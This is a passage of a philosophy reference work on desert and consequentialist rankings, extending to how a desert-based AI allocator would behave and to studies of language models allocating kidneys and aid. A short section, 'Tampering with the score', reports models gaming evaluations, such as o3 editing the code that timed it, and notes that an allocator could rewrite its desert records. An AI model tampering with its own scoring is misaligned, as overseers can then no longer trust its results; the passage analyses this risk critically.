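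A harder case involves only Clara's own injustices. Suppose she knows that unless she gives Ann too little today, she will give in to temptation tomorrow and give two other workers too little. Subtracting W for each of her injustices then favours wronging Ann. We could make the ranking relative to the time as well, so that injustices Clara commits now count for more than those she commits later. The ranking would then favour not wronging Ann, as many people want, but Clara's special responsibility for her own conduct doesn't explain the difference in weight, since tomorrow's injustices would be hers too.

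### Theories that resist the rewriting

Not everyone accepts that any plausible theory can become a ranking. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, sets aside questions of explanation and asks only which verdicts about right and wrong a ranking can match. He takes consequentialism to be the claim that an act is right if and only if its outcome is best on a single complete ranking of possible worlds. He proves that a theory fits this definition exactly when it meets three conditions:

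- **Agent neutrality.** Which outcomes a person may choose from a given set doesn't depend on who is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas.** At least one option is always permissible.
- **Dominance.** If one option is permissible and another is wrong when both are available, the wrong one is never permissible in any choice that includes the permissible one.

Some theories of desert violate each condition. Suppose Clara and Dev each have to choose between a world in which only Clara commits an injustice and a world in which only Dev does. If each must avoid committing injustices, Clara must choose the world in which Dev commits one and Dev must choose the other, which violates agent neutrality.

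The rule that it is always wrong to give someone less than they deserve can create a dilemma. If Ann deserves 8 units, Ben deserves 2, and there are only 6 to share, every division is wrong. A complete ranking of a finite set of divisions always has at least one at the top, so it always permits something.

The dominance condition rules out some theories on which a good enough division is permissible. Suppose we may choose any division that scores at least 80 per cent of the best available score. On the simplest fit formula, giving Ann 8 and Ben 2 scores 10, giving them 7 and 3 scores 8, and giving them 6.5 and 3.5 scores 7. If all three divisions are available, giving them 7 and 3 is permissible and giving them 6.5 and 3.5 is wrong. If Ann can't receive more than 7, so that only those two divisions are available, both are permissible.

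Brown argues that ranking pairs of a world and a person, the obvious way to include agent-relative theories, never gives a single ranking. Clara chooses only among pairs that include her, and Dev only among pairs that include him, so how her pairs compare with his has no effect on what either of them should do. Many different rankings therefore fit the same theory. Brown concludes that under such theories, different people ought to maximize different things. People who accept these theories can say that there is no such thing as "the good", in the sense of one thing that everyone ought to maximize, rather than make the paradoxical-sounding claim that we should sometimes do less good than we could.

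Nathan Robert Howard disagrees in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*. He argues that a theory can combine agent-neutral value with prohibitions like Clara's if agents assess outcomes in the first person. In *Agent-neutral deontology*, Dougherty (2011) argues that some versions of deontology are agent-neutral, so deontologists need not disagree with consequentialists about which acts are right. On one possible view of this kind, even a bystander should prefer that Clara not wrong Ann to save the other two. In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) takes consequentialism to rank options from a neutral perspective, which excludes a ranking that belongs only to Clara.

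Much of this dispute is about which theories count as consequentialist, but for desert it matters more that Clara can follow her own ranking whether or not Dev shares it. Brown's other two conditions are a more serious limit, because they restrict which choices any one person's ranking can support. Dreier replies that theories allowing dilemmas are implausible. Others would let the ranking go in a circle, so that every option ranks below some other and is therefore wrong. A decision-maker couldn't use a circular ranking to choose, but that may be the right result if every option is wrong.

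### Whether the same choices are enough

Dreier also argues that if a theory of duty and a ranking always agree about which acts are right, they are the same theory in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. On this view, the theory of duty offers no further explanation that the ranking could lose, so the argument against rankings fails wherever the two agree.

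That goes too far, because people can agree about what to do for different reasons. The encyclopedia describes someone who thinks that acts are right because God wills them and that God, being perfectly good, wills us to maximize happiness. She agrees with a utilitarian about every act. But if she came to believe that God wills cruelty, she would have to conclude that cruelty is right, whereas the utilitarian wouldn't. Two supervisors could similarly agree to give Ann 8 units, one because she did the work and the other because a rule assigns 8 to people with her record. If the rule changed, only the second would have to change his mind.

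E. F. Carritt and Ross objected to explanations that start from the badness of outcomes. They thought that if broken promises are bad, this is only because it is wrong to break them. Similarly, if Clara's treating Ann justly is good, this is only because Clara ought to do so. Defenders of rankings reverse this explanation. They argue that whenever we act intentionally, we aim at some end, even if the end is only to perform that act. If Omar repays Ruth, he aims at least to repay her. So it is natural to think that his reasons for acting come from his reasons for wanting that end.

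The claim that a ranking gives reasons only to bring about outcomes is less damaging than it first seemed, because "Omar repays Ruth for what she did" is itself an outcome. Portmore goes further in *Consequentializing Constraints* (2021), which combines an agent-relative ranking with a Kantian theory of value. The paper discusses a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Critics say that a ranking can explain why you must refuse only by appealing to a self-indulgent wish to keep your own hands clean. Portmore replies that because you owe the sixth person respect, you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't use her as a mere means, and that killing her is wrong because you ought to prefer that outcome.

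The same account would work for gratitude. Ruth saved Omar's life, so he ought to be grateful to her. He therefore ought to prefer outcomes in which he repays her, and so he ought to repay her. If this is right, the ranking depends on the backward-looking reason and doesn't replace it. This is the best reply to the argument, but it shows only that the explanation could go this way. An opponent can ask why the explanation needs the step about preferences, when Ruth's deed already seems to give Omar a reason to repay her.

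In *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022), Paul Hurley argues that rewriting Aristotelian or Kantian ethics in this way either leaves out something those theories count as relevant to right action, and so changes the verdicts, or includes it and no longer yields a substantive version of consequentialism. The second possibility resembles the earlier objection that a utility over whole histories can fit any behaviour. Portmore's account of gratitude avoids this problem because it specifies which past facts matter and why, but to do so it relies on a claim about gratitude that people who reject rankings also accept.

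### Creating people to reward

The order of explanation can make a practical difference. If Clara should reward Ann because a match between conduct and reward is valuable, she also has a reason to produce more matches. Suppose that on Kagan's standard skyline every peak has a height of 10, and each unit by which a person falls short of what they deserve subtracts 1. Clara has 8 units and can give them to Ann, who deserves 8 and has nothing, or use them to create a new person who will deserve 8 and get it. Giving them to Ann raises her contribution from 2 to 10, a gain of 8, while creating the new person adds 10 and is therefore better in terms of desert.

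This is hard to believe. Having a reason to keep a promise doesn't give anyone a reason to make more promises in order to keep them, and having a reason to reward Ann doesn't seem to give anyone a reason to create more people who deserve rewards. Feldman's theory faces the same problem, because its total includes anyone we bring into the world.

A defender can switch to the sea-level skyline, which puts every peak at zero. Giving the units to Ann then gains 8 in desert, while creating the new person gains nothing. The case therefore counts against rankings that treat matches as positive goods, but not against all rankings. Still, the sea-level skyline seems right here largely because we already think of what Ann deserves as a claim to satisfy, which is the idea the backward-looking reason was supposed to express.

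### Wigley's objection to Feldman

Wigley (2012), in *Justicized consequentialism*, argues that Feldman can answer the objection from justice only by presupposing deontological constraints, or duty-based limits on pursuing good results. He also argues that we can't explain the value of justice without appealing to duty, so the theory isn't consequentialist "all the way down". *The Right, the Good and the Problem of Distinct Identities* gives the reason mentioned earlier, that justice has absolute priority over welfare in Feldman's axiology, and adds that the value of justice in the theory is entirely derivative.

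The claim about priority doesn't apply to all theories of this kind. On the squared-gap formula, giving Ben 4 units more than he deserves is an improvement if c is small enough. But avoiding Wigley's objection in this way makes Cooley's harder to answer, because if justice has only a finite weight, enough welfare can justify a gross injustice. Giving justice absolute priority wouldn't be enough to protect Ann either, since Dev's two workers would also suffer injustices, and a neutral ranking would still favour preventing two injustices over preventing one.

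Wigley's point about derivative value is an objection to the explanation, so it would stand even if the ranking gave the right choice in every case. Whether it succeeds depends on whether desert is a matter of duty. The person who deserves a change of luck is a counterexample to that view. Nobody has a duty to improve her luck, so the value of its improving can't come from a duty. Some of the value of people getting what they deserve therefore seems to be independent of duty. Wigley's explanation is more plausible for Clara, because the most objectionable thing about giving Ann 2 units seems to be that Clara would be wronging her.

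### Desert as a duty

The alternative is to leave desert out of the value of outcomes and treat it as one of Ross's several duties. Ross called these duties "prima facie", meaning that we ought to fulfil each one unless it conflicts with a stronger one. The encyclopedia's entry on desert describes the duty here as ensuring that people get what they deserve.

Clara's duty has to be to treat people as they deserve in her own dealings with them. If it were a duty to ensure that each worker gets what they deserve, she would have one such duty concerning Ann and two concerning Dev's workers, and she would fulfil more of them by wronging Ann. The narrower duty deals easily with the cases that cause trouble for rankings. Clara's duty to Ann forbids wronging her, though Clara may also have a weaker duty to help Dev's workers. Omar has a duty of gratitude to Ruth that the stranger doesn't have. Nobody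 has a duty to reward people who don't exist, or to create them so that such a duty will arise.

The duty view is harder to defend when nobody can act. If a decent person dies after a life of undeserved misery that nobody could have prevented, no one has failed in a duty. Many people would still think something has gone wrong, and that a world where decent people do well would be better.

Judith Jarvis Thomson would reject that last thought as it stands because, like some other opponents of consequentialism, she denies that whole worlds have value. One reason to deny this is that anything good is good in some particular way, such as being good for someone or good at something, and a world doesn't seem to be good in any such way. If she is right, Feldman's and Kagan's theories have no subject matter, but there can still be a duty to treat people as they deserve. We can also say that the decent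 person's life went badly for her and that we ought to wish it had gone better.

Thomson's view still doesn't rule out rankings. Portmore takes a ranking to describe what an agent ought to prefer, and Brown allows a consequentialist to define "the good" as whatever we ought to maximize. Neither requires a world to be good in the sense Thomson rejects. Her denial undermines the explanation that appeals to the value of worlds, but a decision-maker could keep using the same ranking and make the same choices.

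A ranking also has a practical advantage over a list of duties. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that Ann did the work and a 30 per cent chance that Ben did. The duty to treat each as they deserve doesn't by itself determine what to do. On the simplest fit formula, giving Ann 8 units and Ben 2 has an expected score of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, compared with 4 for equal shares. The philosopher Seth Lazar turns his theory of duty into a ranking so that he can apply decision theory to choices under uncertainty. He doesn't claim that the ranking explains the duties. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017), S. Andrew Schroeder says that whether we should rewrite a theory as a ranking is a more important question than whether we can, and for Lazar's purpose, getting the choices right is enough.

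### The attitude to the person

Recording past conduct in the state may not capture everything a person deserves. Suppose Ines pulled a child from a river sixty years ago. She and the child's family have forgotten the rescue, but the record still lists it. She deserves 5 units for it, and then she wins 5 units in a raffle. On the fit formulas, she now has exactly what she deserves. If Feinberg is right, she still hasn't received what she deserves at the most basic level, because nobody has thanked her.

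The reason to thank Ines comes from the rescue, so it remains even if everyone forgets it. But only someone who knows about the rescue can act on that reason. A decision-maker that reads the record can send Ines the 5 units and tell her what they are for. We can revise the ranking to record why she received the units as well as how many, so that thanking her for the rescue ranks above the raffle win.

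It is difficult to aim directly at an outcome that includes gratitude. If Omar thanks Ruth only because outcomes in which he thanks her rank higher, he isn't really expressing gratitude. Brown makes a similar point about sleep, which we can rarely achieve by trying. He answers it by treating consequentialism as a standard of right action rather than a procedure for making decisions. In the same way, the best outcome may be one in which Omar never thinks about the ranking and is simply grateful. This would preserve his gratitude, but it would come from recognizing what Ruth did, and the ranking would imply only that it is good for him to be grateful.

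Preferring one outcome to another is also a different kind of attitude from gratitude. The mixed feelings that Hurka thinks we should have about a deserved punishment are attitudes to an outcome, and the additive formula could accommodate them. But gratitude and resentment are attitudes to a person, and adding a term to the formula only gives us another reason to prefer some outcomes to others.

For much of what people deserve, this may not matter. Few employees want gratitude from the payroll office, and Ann may be content with 8 units from someone who has never thought about her. She would probably not be content if the office sent her extra units in place of the apology that Ben owes her.

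## How an AI that allocates by desert would behave

A payroll office that has never thought about Ann could just as well be a program. Suppose an AI system divides welfare among people, and its utility is the squared-gap formula with c set to 0.1. Each person then contributes

V(p, d) = p − 0.1(p − d)².

Suppose also that d is what the person really deserves, regardless of what the record lists, so the system gains nothing by altering the record. The derivations below are this reference's own.

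### Dividing a fixed amount under uncertainty

The system will rarely know exactly what someone deserves. Let μ be the person's expected desert, the average of the possible levels weighted by their probabilities. Let σ² be the variance, the average squared distance between the person's actual desert and μ. The expected contribution is then

p − 0.1(p − μ)² − 0.1σ².

The last term is the same whatever the person receives. Uncertainty therefore lowers the expected score, but the system should divide the welfare as if each person deserved exactly μ. Moving welfare from one person to another leaves total welfare unchanged, so it helps only if it brings the two closer to being equally far above or below their expected deserts. With B units to divide among n people whose expected deserts add up to M, the best amount for each person is

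p = μ + (B − M)/n.

Everyone gets their expected desert plus an equal share of any surplus, or minus an equal share of any shortfall.

Suppose a worker deserves 8 units and a cheater deserves 2. There is a 70 per cent chance that Ann worked and Ben cheated, and a 30 per cent chance of the reverse, so Ann's expected desert is 6.2 units and Ben's is 3.8. The squared-gap formula gives them those amounts if there are ten units to divide, and 7.2 and 4.8 if there are 12. The simplest fit formula instead gives Ann 8 of the ten units and Ben 2, as if the likelier past were certain. The squared-gap division of the ten units is sure to be wrong, since Ann deserves either 8 or 2, but it avoids the largest errors.

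People face the same problem when they can't tell whether someone earned a reward. Cappelen, Möllerström and colleagues (2022) studied how people in the United States and Norway redistribute money between two workers when the higher earner may have performed better or may only have been lucky. Suppose the higher earner has 6 units and the other worker has none. The higher earner deserves all 6 if performance decided the outcome, but each worker deserves 3 if luck did. Under the squared-gap formula, someone who thinks luck and performance equally likely should leave the higher earner with 4.5.

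### The value of monitoring

Suppose that two people's deserts are independent and each has a variance of 9. While the system doesn't know them, this variance lowers the expected score by 0.1 × (9 + 9) = 1.8. If it learns both, it can leave each person equally far from what they deserve. Each person's gap is then half the difference between the budget and the sum of their deserts. That sum has a variance of 18, so the variance now lowers the expected score by 2 × 0.1 × 18/4 = 0.9. Learning both deserts therefore raises the expected score by 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9.

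The other 0.9 remains because the budget is fixed, so the system has nothing extra to give if both people turn out to deserve more than expected. When the amounts the two people deserve always add up to the same total, as they do for Ann and Ben, learning the truth recovers the whole 1.8.

The system therefore has a reason to watch what people do. If the budget matches their total expected desert, and being watched would make each of them worse off by less than about 0.43 units, it would gain by monitoring two such people. The incentive is stronger in larger groups, because a surprise about one person makes less difference to the total. For a thousand workers with independent deserts, each with a variance of 9, full information is worth about 899 units, or 0.9 per worker instead of 0.45.

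Some people would welcome being watched. If Ann worked, proof of it raises her share from 6.2 units to 8. But the formula counts the intrusion only to the extent that it lowers somebody's welfare. If people also have a right not to be watched, the designer has to add that right separately.

A fixed budget creates another unwelcome incentive. Suppose Ann and Ben each deserve 5 units and get them, for a score of 10. Ann then does something that raises what she deserves to 8, but there are still only 10 units to share. The best division is now 6.5 and 3.5, which scores 9.55. Unless her deed produces at least 0.45 units of value in some other way, the system would do better to discourage it. This resembles Tadros's example of corrupting the saint. The system has no such reason to discourage her if it may choose only how to divide welfare and not how to influence conduct.

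### No budget limit

If the system can create unlimited welfare, each unit a person receives beyond what they deserve adds 1 to their welfare but worsens the fit by an amount that grows with the excess. The two effects balance when the person has 5 units more than they deserve, so Ann gets 13 and Ben gets 7. For any value of c, the excess is 1/(2c).

The same rule applies to someone who deserves to suffer. If his desert is −10, the best welfare for him is −5, which scores −5 − 2.5 = −7.5. Leaving him at zero scores −10. So the system makes him suffer 5 units, even if this deters, compensates and protects nobody. It would make anyone whose expected desert is below −5 suffer to some degree.

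Because only expected desert matters, the system may also punish people who are probably innocent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a man deserves −60 and a 90 per cent chance that he deserves zero. His expected desert is −6, so the system makes him suffer 1 unit. Criminal courts demand strong proof because they consider it worse to punish the innocent than to acquit the guilty. The formula has nothing like this presumption of innocence, because it penalises giving people less than they deserve no more heavily than giving them more by the same amount.

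The table compares four rules for the man who certainly deserves −10.

| Rule | Best welfare for him | Score there | Score at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gap, c = 0.1 | −5 | −7.5 | −10 |
| Squared gap, c = 0.05 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Simplest fit formula | −10 or anything above | −10 | −10 |
| Squared gap, c = 0.1, no desert below zero | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Halving c spares this man, but anyone who deserves less than −10 still suffers.

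The simplest fit formula gives no reason to hurt him or to spare him, but uncertainty about what he deserves is enough to settle the choice. On this formula, another unit of welfare is an improvement whenever there is any chance that the person deserves more than they have. If there is any chance that a man deserves nothing worse than zero, it is therefore always better to leave him at zero than to put him below it. This protects the innocent, but it also spares the guilty whenever there is any doubt that they deserve to be below zero.

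The last row follows the moderates in Kagan's discussion, who think that nobody deserves to suffer. The system then never inflicts suffering when there is no budget limit, but it still might when there is one. Suppose this man now counts as deserving zero, Ann deserves 8, and there are 4 units to share. Putting Ann at 6 and him at −2 leaves each of them 2 units short of what they deserve and scores 3.2, whereas giving Ann all 4 units and leaving him at zero scores 2.4. If the system could make him work for Ann's benefit, it would. A moderate designer therefore needs a floor on what people receive as well as on what they deserve.

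### When to check

A system that makes many allocations also needs a rule for when to score them. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two plans for sending 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. Under the first, country A gets 20,000 a month for two months, and then country B gets the same. Under the second, each country gets 10,000 every month. Both plans give each country 40,000 in total, but under the first, A is ahead by 20,000 doses after one month and 40,000 after two. People in B who fall ill in the second month may reasonably call this unfair.

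In their simplest example, a teacher-like distributor gives 24 doughnuts to three children, who eat them immediately. The present state then has no record of how many each child has had, so the distributor needs a memory, as in the case of Ann and Ben.

Alamdari and colleagues give a general definition of fairness with three parts. A status function maps the history so far to a number for each person, such as how many doughnuts they have had. A filter selects when to assess fairness, such as at every step, every month or only at the end. An aggregation function combines the numbers from those moments into one score. Their learning algorithm, FairQCM, generates extra experiences that didn't happen. They report that it learns fair policies from less data than methods that use the whole history or a neural memory.

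The theory concerns fairness rather than desert, but its status function can be any function of the history, so it could return each person's squared gap. The choice of filter then matters morally. If the system checks only in December, it can pay Ben in January and make Ann wait all year without lowering its score, whereas with monthly checks her wait lowers the score. This is the disagreement about delayed punishment applied to rewards, and the formula for a single division doesn't settle it.

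### What language models do with past conduct

Current language models don't calculate desert levels from a formula when asked to choose between claimants. Two 2026 studies examined how they choose, and the results support different conclusions.

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 language models a choice between two patients who needed the same kidney. Patient B had drunk heavily, taken drugs or smoked, but had since stopped. Patient A had no such history. They tested seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 configurations. Each configuration completed ten separate sessions per condition, answering as if it were a participant in the earlier human study that supplied the scenarios.

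| | Choose Patient A | Rating of "unfair to decide by B's behaviour", out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 67.6% | 3.9 |
| Models with reasoning | 9.4% | 5.6 (all models together) |
| Models without reasoning | 24.7% | 5.6 (all models together) |

Most of the models' remaining answers were to choose at random. Of the human answers, 3.2 per cent favoured Patient B, so a little under 30 per cent were for a random choice. In a related set of scenarios, models and humans gave almost identical average ratings of the patient's responsibility for the behaviour, 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. Hosseini and colleagues inspected the models' written reasoning and found that most of the models that rated B highly responsible and still chose at random had acknowledged his responsibility, then set it aside for the sake of equal treatment.

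A squared-gap allocator would behave differently from both the models and the people. Suppose the kidney is worth 10 units, A deserves 10 and B deserves 8, and whoever misses out has nothing. Giving it to A scores 3.6, giving it to B scores −0.4, and a coin toss has an expected score of 1.6. The allocator would give A the kidney every time, however small the difference in desert, and a lottery would be as good only if A and B deserved the same. One model, Llama-4-Scout, came close to this, almost always choosing A and never choosing at random.

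So the models' answers are compatible with giving weight to desert, as long as smoking doesn't lower what a person deserves. That view is plausible, because B harmed himself but wronged nobody, and a person can be responsible for an illness without deserving to go untreated.

What B knew also affected the models' choices more than people's. The models without reasoning chose A in 37.4 per cent of cases when B knew of the risk, but in only 12.6 per cent when he neither knew nor could easily have found out. People's answers barely changed. If desert requires responsibility, the models' answers are probably the better ones here.

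In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) found much more willingness to discriminate. He asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people appealing for help with medical bills, rent or education, and varied the cause of their need. On average, people whose need had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more than people whose need had a mildly blameworthy cause, such as quitting a job. The mildly blameworthy group received $691 more than people whose need had a heavily blamed cause, such as losing a job through drinking. But people in the heavily blamed group who said they were getting treatment received $795 more than those who didn't, which roughly erased the difference.

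These gaps were several times larger than any that depended on the claimant's race or gender. Most models split the money equally when appeals differed only in the name, but the models almost never did so when only the cause of need differed. The gaps follow the order that surveys of attitudes to welfare would predict. Lukk wrote the appeals to resemble real crowdfunding campaigns, but he had no human answers to the same appeals, so nobody knows whether people would make the gaps as large. He warns against treating agreement with those attitudes as a sign of justice.

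The studies' results may differ because of what was being divided. Someone can be penalised slightly by getting a little less money, but a kidney can't be divided, and a patient who doesn't get one may die. The kidney study also included a direct question about whether it would be unfair to decide by past behaviour, although the models still preferred a random choice when given only the allocation question. The models' general attitudes to blame don't seem to explain the difference. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern on kidneys, but it followed the expected order for causes of need less strongly than all but two of Lukk's other models.

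Neither study uses the experiment that economists usually run with people. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) runs it with MBA students. Two workers compete for a prize, and a spectator who knows how much luck determined the result decides how much of the winner's earnings to give to the loser. Egalitarians divide the money equally, libertarians let the winner keep it all, and meritocrats accept the inequality only if performance produced it. Running this experiment with a language model would separate effort from luck more cleanly than a story about smoking, which also raises questions about harm and self-control.

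Other experiments test whether models punish. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), the participant judges 60 divisions of $30 proposed by one player to another. Accepting a division earns the participant $10, while rejecting it costs some of that money but wipes out the proposer's earnings. Several of the five models tested behaved roughly as people did. But in *Outraged AI* (2025), the odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1.

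The models in *Outraged AI* also punished in a different pattern from people. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishing became more expensive. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the split went from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high, and cost made less difference to it. Keeping one extra dollar is a tiny wrong, so any of the fit formulas would lower the proposer's desert only slightly. An allocator that wipes out the proposer's earnings for it is enforcing a rule rather than giving him what he deserves. These models are now old, so the finding may not hold for newer ones.

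A designer who wants a language model to follow a particular theory of desert should probably give it the formula. *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) found that several models told to be fair tended to increase collective welfare instead of distributing benefits equally. Models followed a given criterion best when it was stated as a mathematical objective without the word "fairness", which led them to add considerations outside the objective. If this carries over to desert, a model given the squared-gap formula would follow it more faithfully, including in cases where the formula favors pointless suffering.

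### Tampering with the score

The assumption that the system gains nothing by altering its record is a strong one. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described cases in which recent models had raised their scores by interfering with the scoring. For example, OpenAI's o3 was asked to make a program run faster, but instead changed the code that timed it.

The desert level in the record is the allocator's equivalent of the timer. With no budget limit, an honest system stops 5 units above what each person deserves because the penalty for poor fit becomes too great. A system that can edit the record can list everyone as deserving whatever they get, which removes the penalty, so it has no reason to stop.

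Someone other than the system can keep the record as a precaution, but the system's reports about people's conduct may still go into it, and a false report can distort the record as much as an edited entry can. So the people who check the record need some evidence about Ann's year that doesn't come from the system.

### Disagreement over what people deserve

Even if the record is accurate and the system can't alter it, someone still has to decide how conduct translates into desert, and people disagree about this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Boylan's example of two puzzle makers. One receives a puzzle that is 80 per cent complete and finishes it. The other starts from nothing, completes 80 per cent and doesn't finish. By the usual convention the first gets the credit, though he did only a quarter as much of the work as the second.

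If there are ten units to divide, rewarding completion gives the first puzzle maker all ten, while rewarding work gives him two. A system that gives these views equal credence could treat the disagreement like any other uncertainty and give him six. But watching the puzzle makers more closely wouldn't help it decide, since it already knows what each of them did. The value of monitoring calculated earlier applies only to uncertainty about facts.

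Views of fairness also vary by country. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Across the World*, found the meritocratic view most common in the Western world, with substantial support for the libertarian and egalitarian views in many countries. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, found that Americans and Norwegians had significantly different views of fairness but gave similar weight to efficiency. A single allocator used in both countries would have to impose one country's view on the other or treat the same conduct differently in each.

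Defenders of desert can point out that people disagree about every theory of how to divide goods, including equal division. But allocating by desert also requires a scale that sets exactly how much less Ben should get for cheating, such as six units, and equal division doesn't. Most people would agree that Ann should get more than Ben, but far fewer would agree on how much more.

### Rawls, Scanlon and free will

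Hosseini and colleagues compare the language models' refusal to act on responsibility with the views of Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, who both object to the kind of allocator described here.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls discusses the common-sense idea that justice is happiness in proportion to virtue. Its supporters concede that no society could fully achieve this, but think societies should try. Rawls rejects it even as an aim. One of his reasons is that people's efforts depend partly on luck and there seems to be no way to discount for their good fortune, so he concludes that rewarding desert is impracticable.

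An AI system could not fully solve this problem with more data. To discount for Ann's good fortune, it would have to know how hard she would have worked with Ben's upbringing, and how hard he would have worked with hers. A complete record of what they both did doesn't contain that. Better data might give a rough estimate, and the squared-gap formula gives a higher value to outcomes closer to what people deserve, so a defender can say that a rough match is better than none. This answers the point about practicality but not Rawls's view that we shouldn't try to match what people get to what they deserve.

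In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon rejects as indefensible what he calls the desert thesis, the claim that when someone has done wrong, it is morally better that they suffer some loss as a result. He thinks a penalty needs another kind of justification, such as protecting people, and that the wrongdoer must have had a fair chance to avoid it. The allocator that leaves a man at −5 because −5 scores higher than zero is acting on the desert thesis.

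The moderate version of the formula avoids much of this objection because it never counts suffering as deserved. Another problem comes from Scanlon's later work, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a central place to Feinberg's distinction between deserved attitudes and the treatment that expresses them. If a program has no attitudes, the units it gives Ann don't express any, unless the people who set it up mean them to.

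Sceptics about free will deny that anybody deserves reward or punishment in the basic sense. Galen Strawson argues that to be truly responsible for what you do, you would have to be responsible for the way you are. That would require having chosen your character on the basis of an earlier character, which you would also have to have chosen, and so on without end. Derk Pereboom thinks we lack the control that basic desert requires, though he allows that we may still restrain dangerous people to protect others.

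An allocator could give this view some weight, say a probability of one half. Suppose that if the sceptics are right, everyone deserves the same whatever they did. If that common level is 5 units, Ann's expected desert falls from 8 to 6.5 and Ben's rises from 2 to 3.5. If the common level is zero, the man who would otherwise deserve −10 has an expected desert of −5, and the system with no budget limit leaves him at zero. But a man who would otherwise deserve −20 still suffers 5 units, even though the system gives a probability of one half to nobody deserving to suffer.

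Many people would find that worse than giving Ann a bonus on the same odds. One possible reason, reported by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that deserving a harm takes more responsibility than deserving a benefit. A designer who accepts this could forbid the system to inflict suffering unless it is nearly certain that the suffering is deserved. The designer would have to add that restriction separately, because the formula uses only the average.

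### The ban on social scoring

The European Union's AI Act already limits such a system. Article 5, whose prohibitions took effect in February 2025, bans using AI to score people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to certain kinds of unfavourable treatment. The treatment must be unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.

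A program that divides a yearly bonus according to that year's work probably avoids the first condition, because the data and the bonus both relate to the job. It is debatable whether a split of 2 units to 8 is proportionate to Ben's cheating. A system that kept one lifetime desert level for Ben and used it to decide his bonus, his flat and his place on a waiting list would be much closer to what the Act forbids. Yet that design follows naturally from a theory that sums up everything he has done in a single number. The problem is worse because the system could improve its estimate of that number by monitoring any part of Ben's life.

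A defender of desert can accept the ban without giving up the theory. The world may be better when people get what they deserve, and it may still be wrong for any company or government to score them, because the scorers would make mistakes and abuse their power. But a defender who argues this way concedes that the allocator shouldn't exist, at least on the scale the theory suggests.

### A narrower kind of desert

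Another reply is to limit which goods the system distributes and on what grounds. In his later book *Distributive Justice*, Feldman argues that justice requires a country to give its citizens the political and economic goods they deserve from it, such as security, basic rights, education and health care. Citizens deserve these goods mainly because they need them, not because of how good they have been. He doesn't claim that a government should match people's overall happiness to their overall virtue.

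Basing desert on need avoids several of the objections. A need for health care doesn't depend on free will, and a government can usually find out who is ill without knowing who is virtuous. It also fits the answers of the language models that declined to count Patient B's smoking against him. Its defenders still have to specify which needs count and how to rank them when there isn't enough for everyone. Some philosophers will also doubt that need is a base for desert, since "desert" usually suggests something a person has done.

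The narrower theory also makes the record of conduct much less important, because need is a fact about the present. Ann and Ben have the same needs, so if the ten units were political and economic goods of Feldman's kind, the system would give each of them five, regardless of who had cheated.
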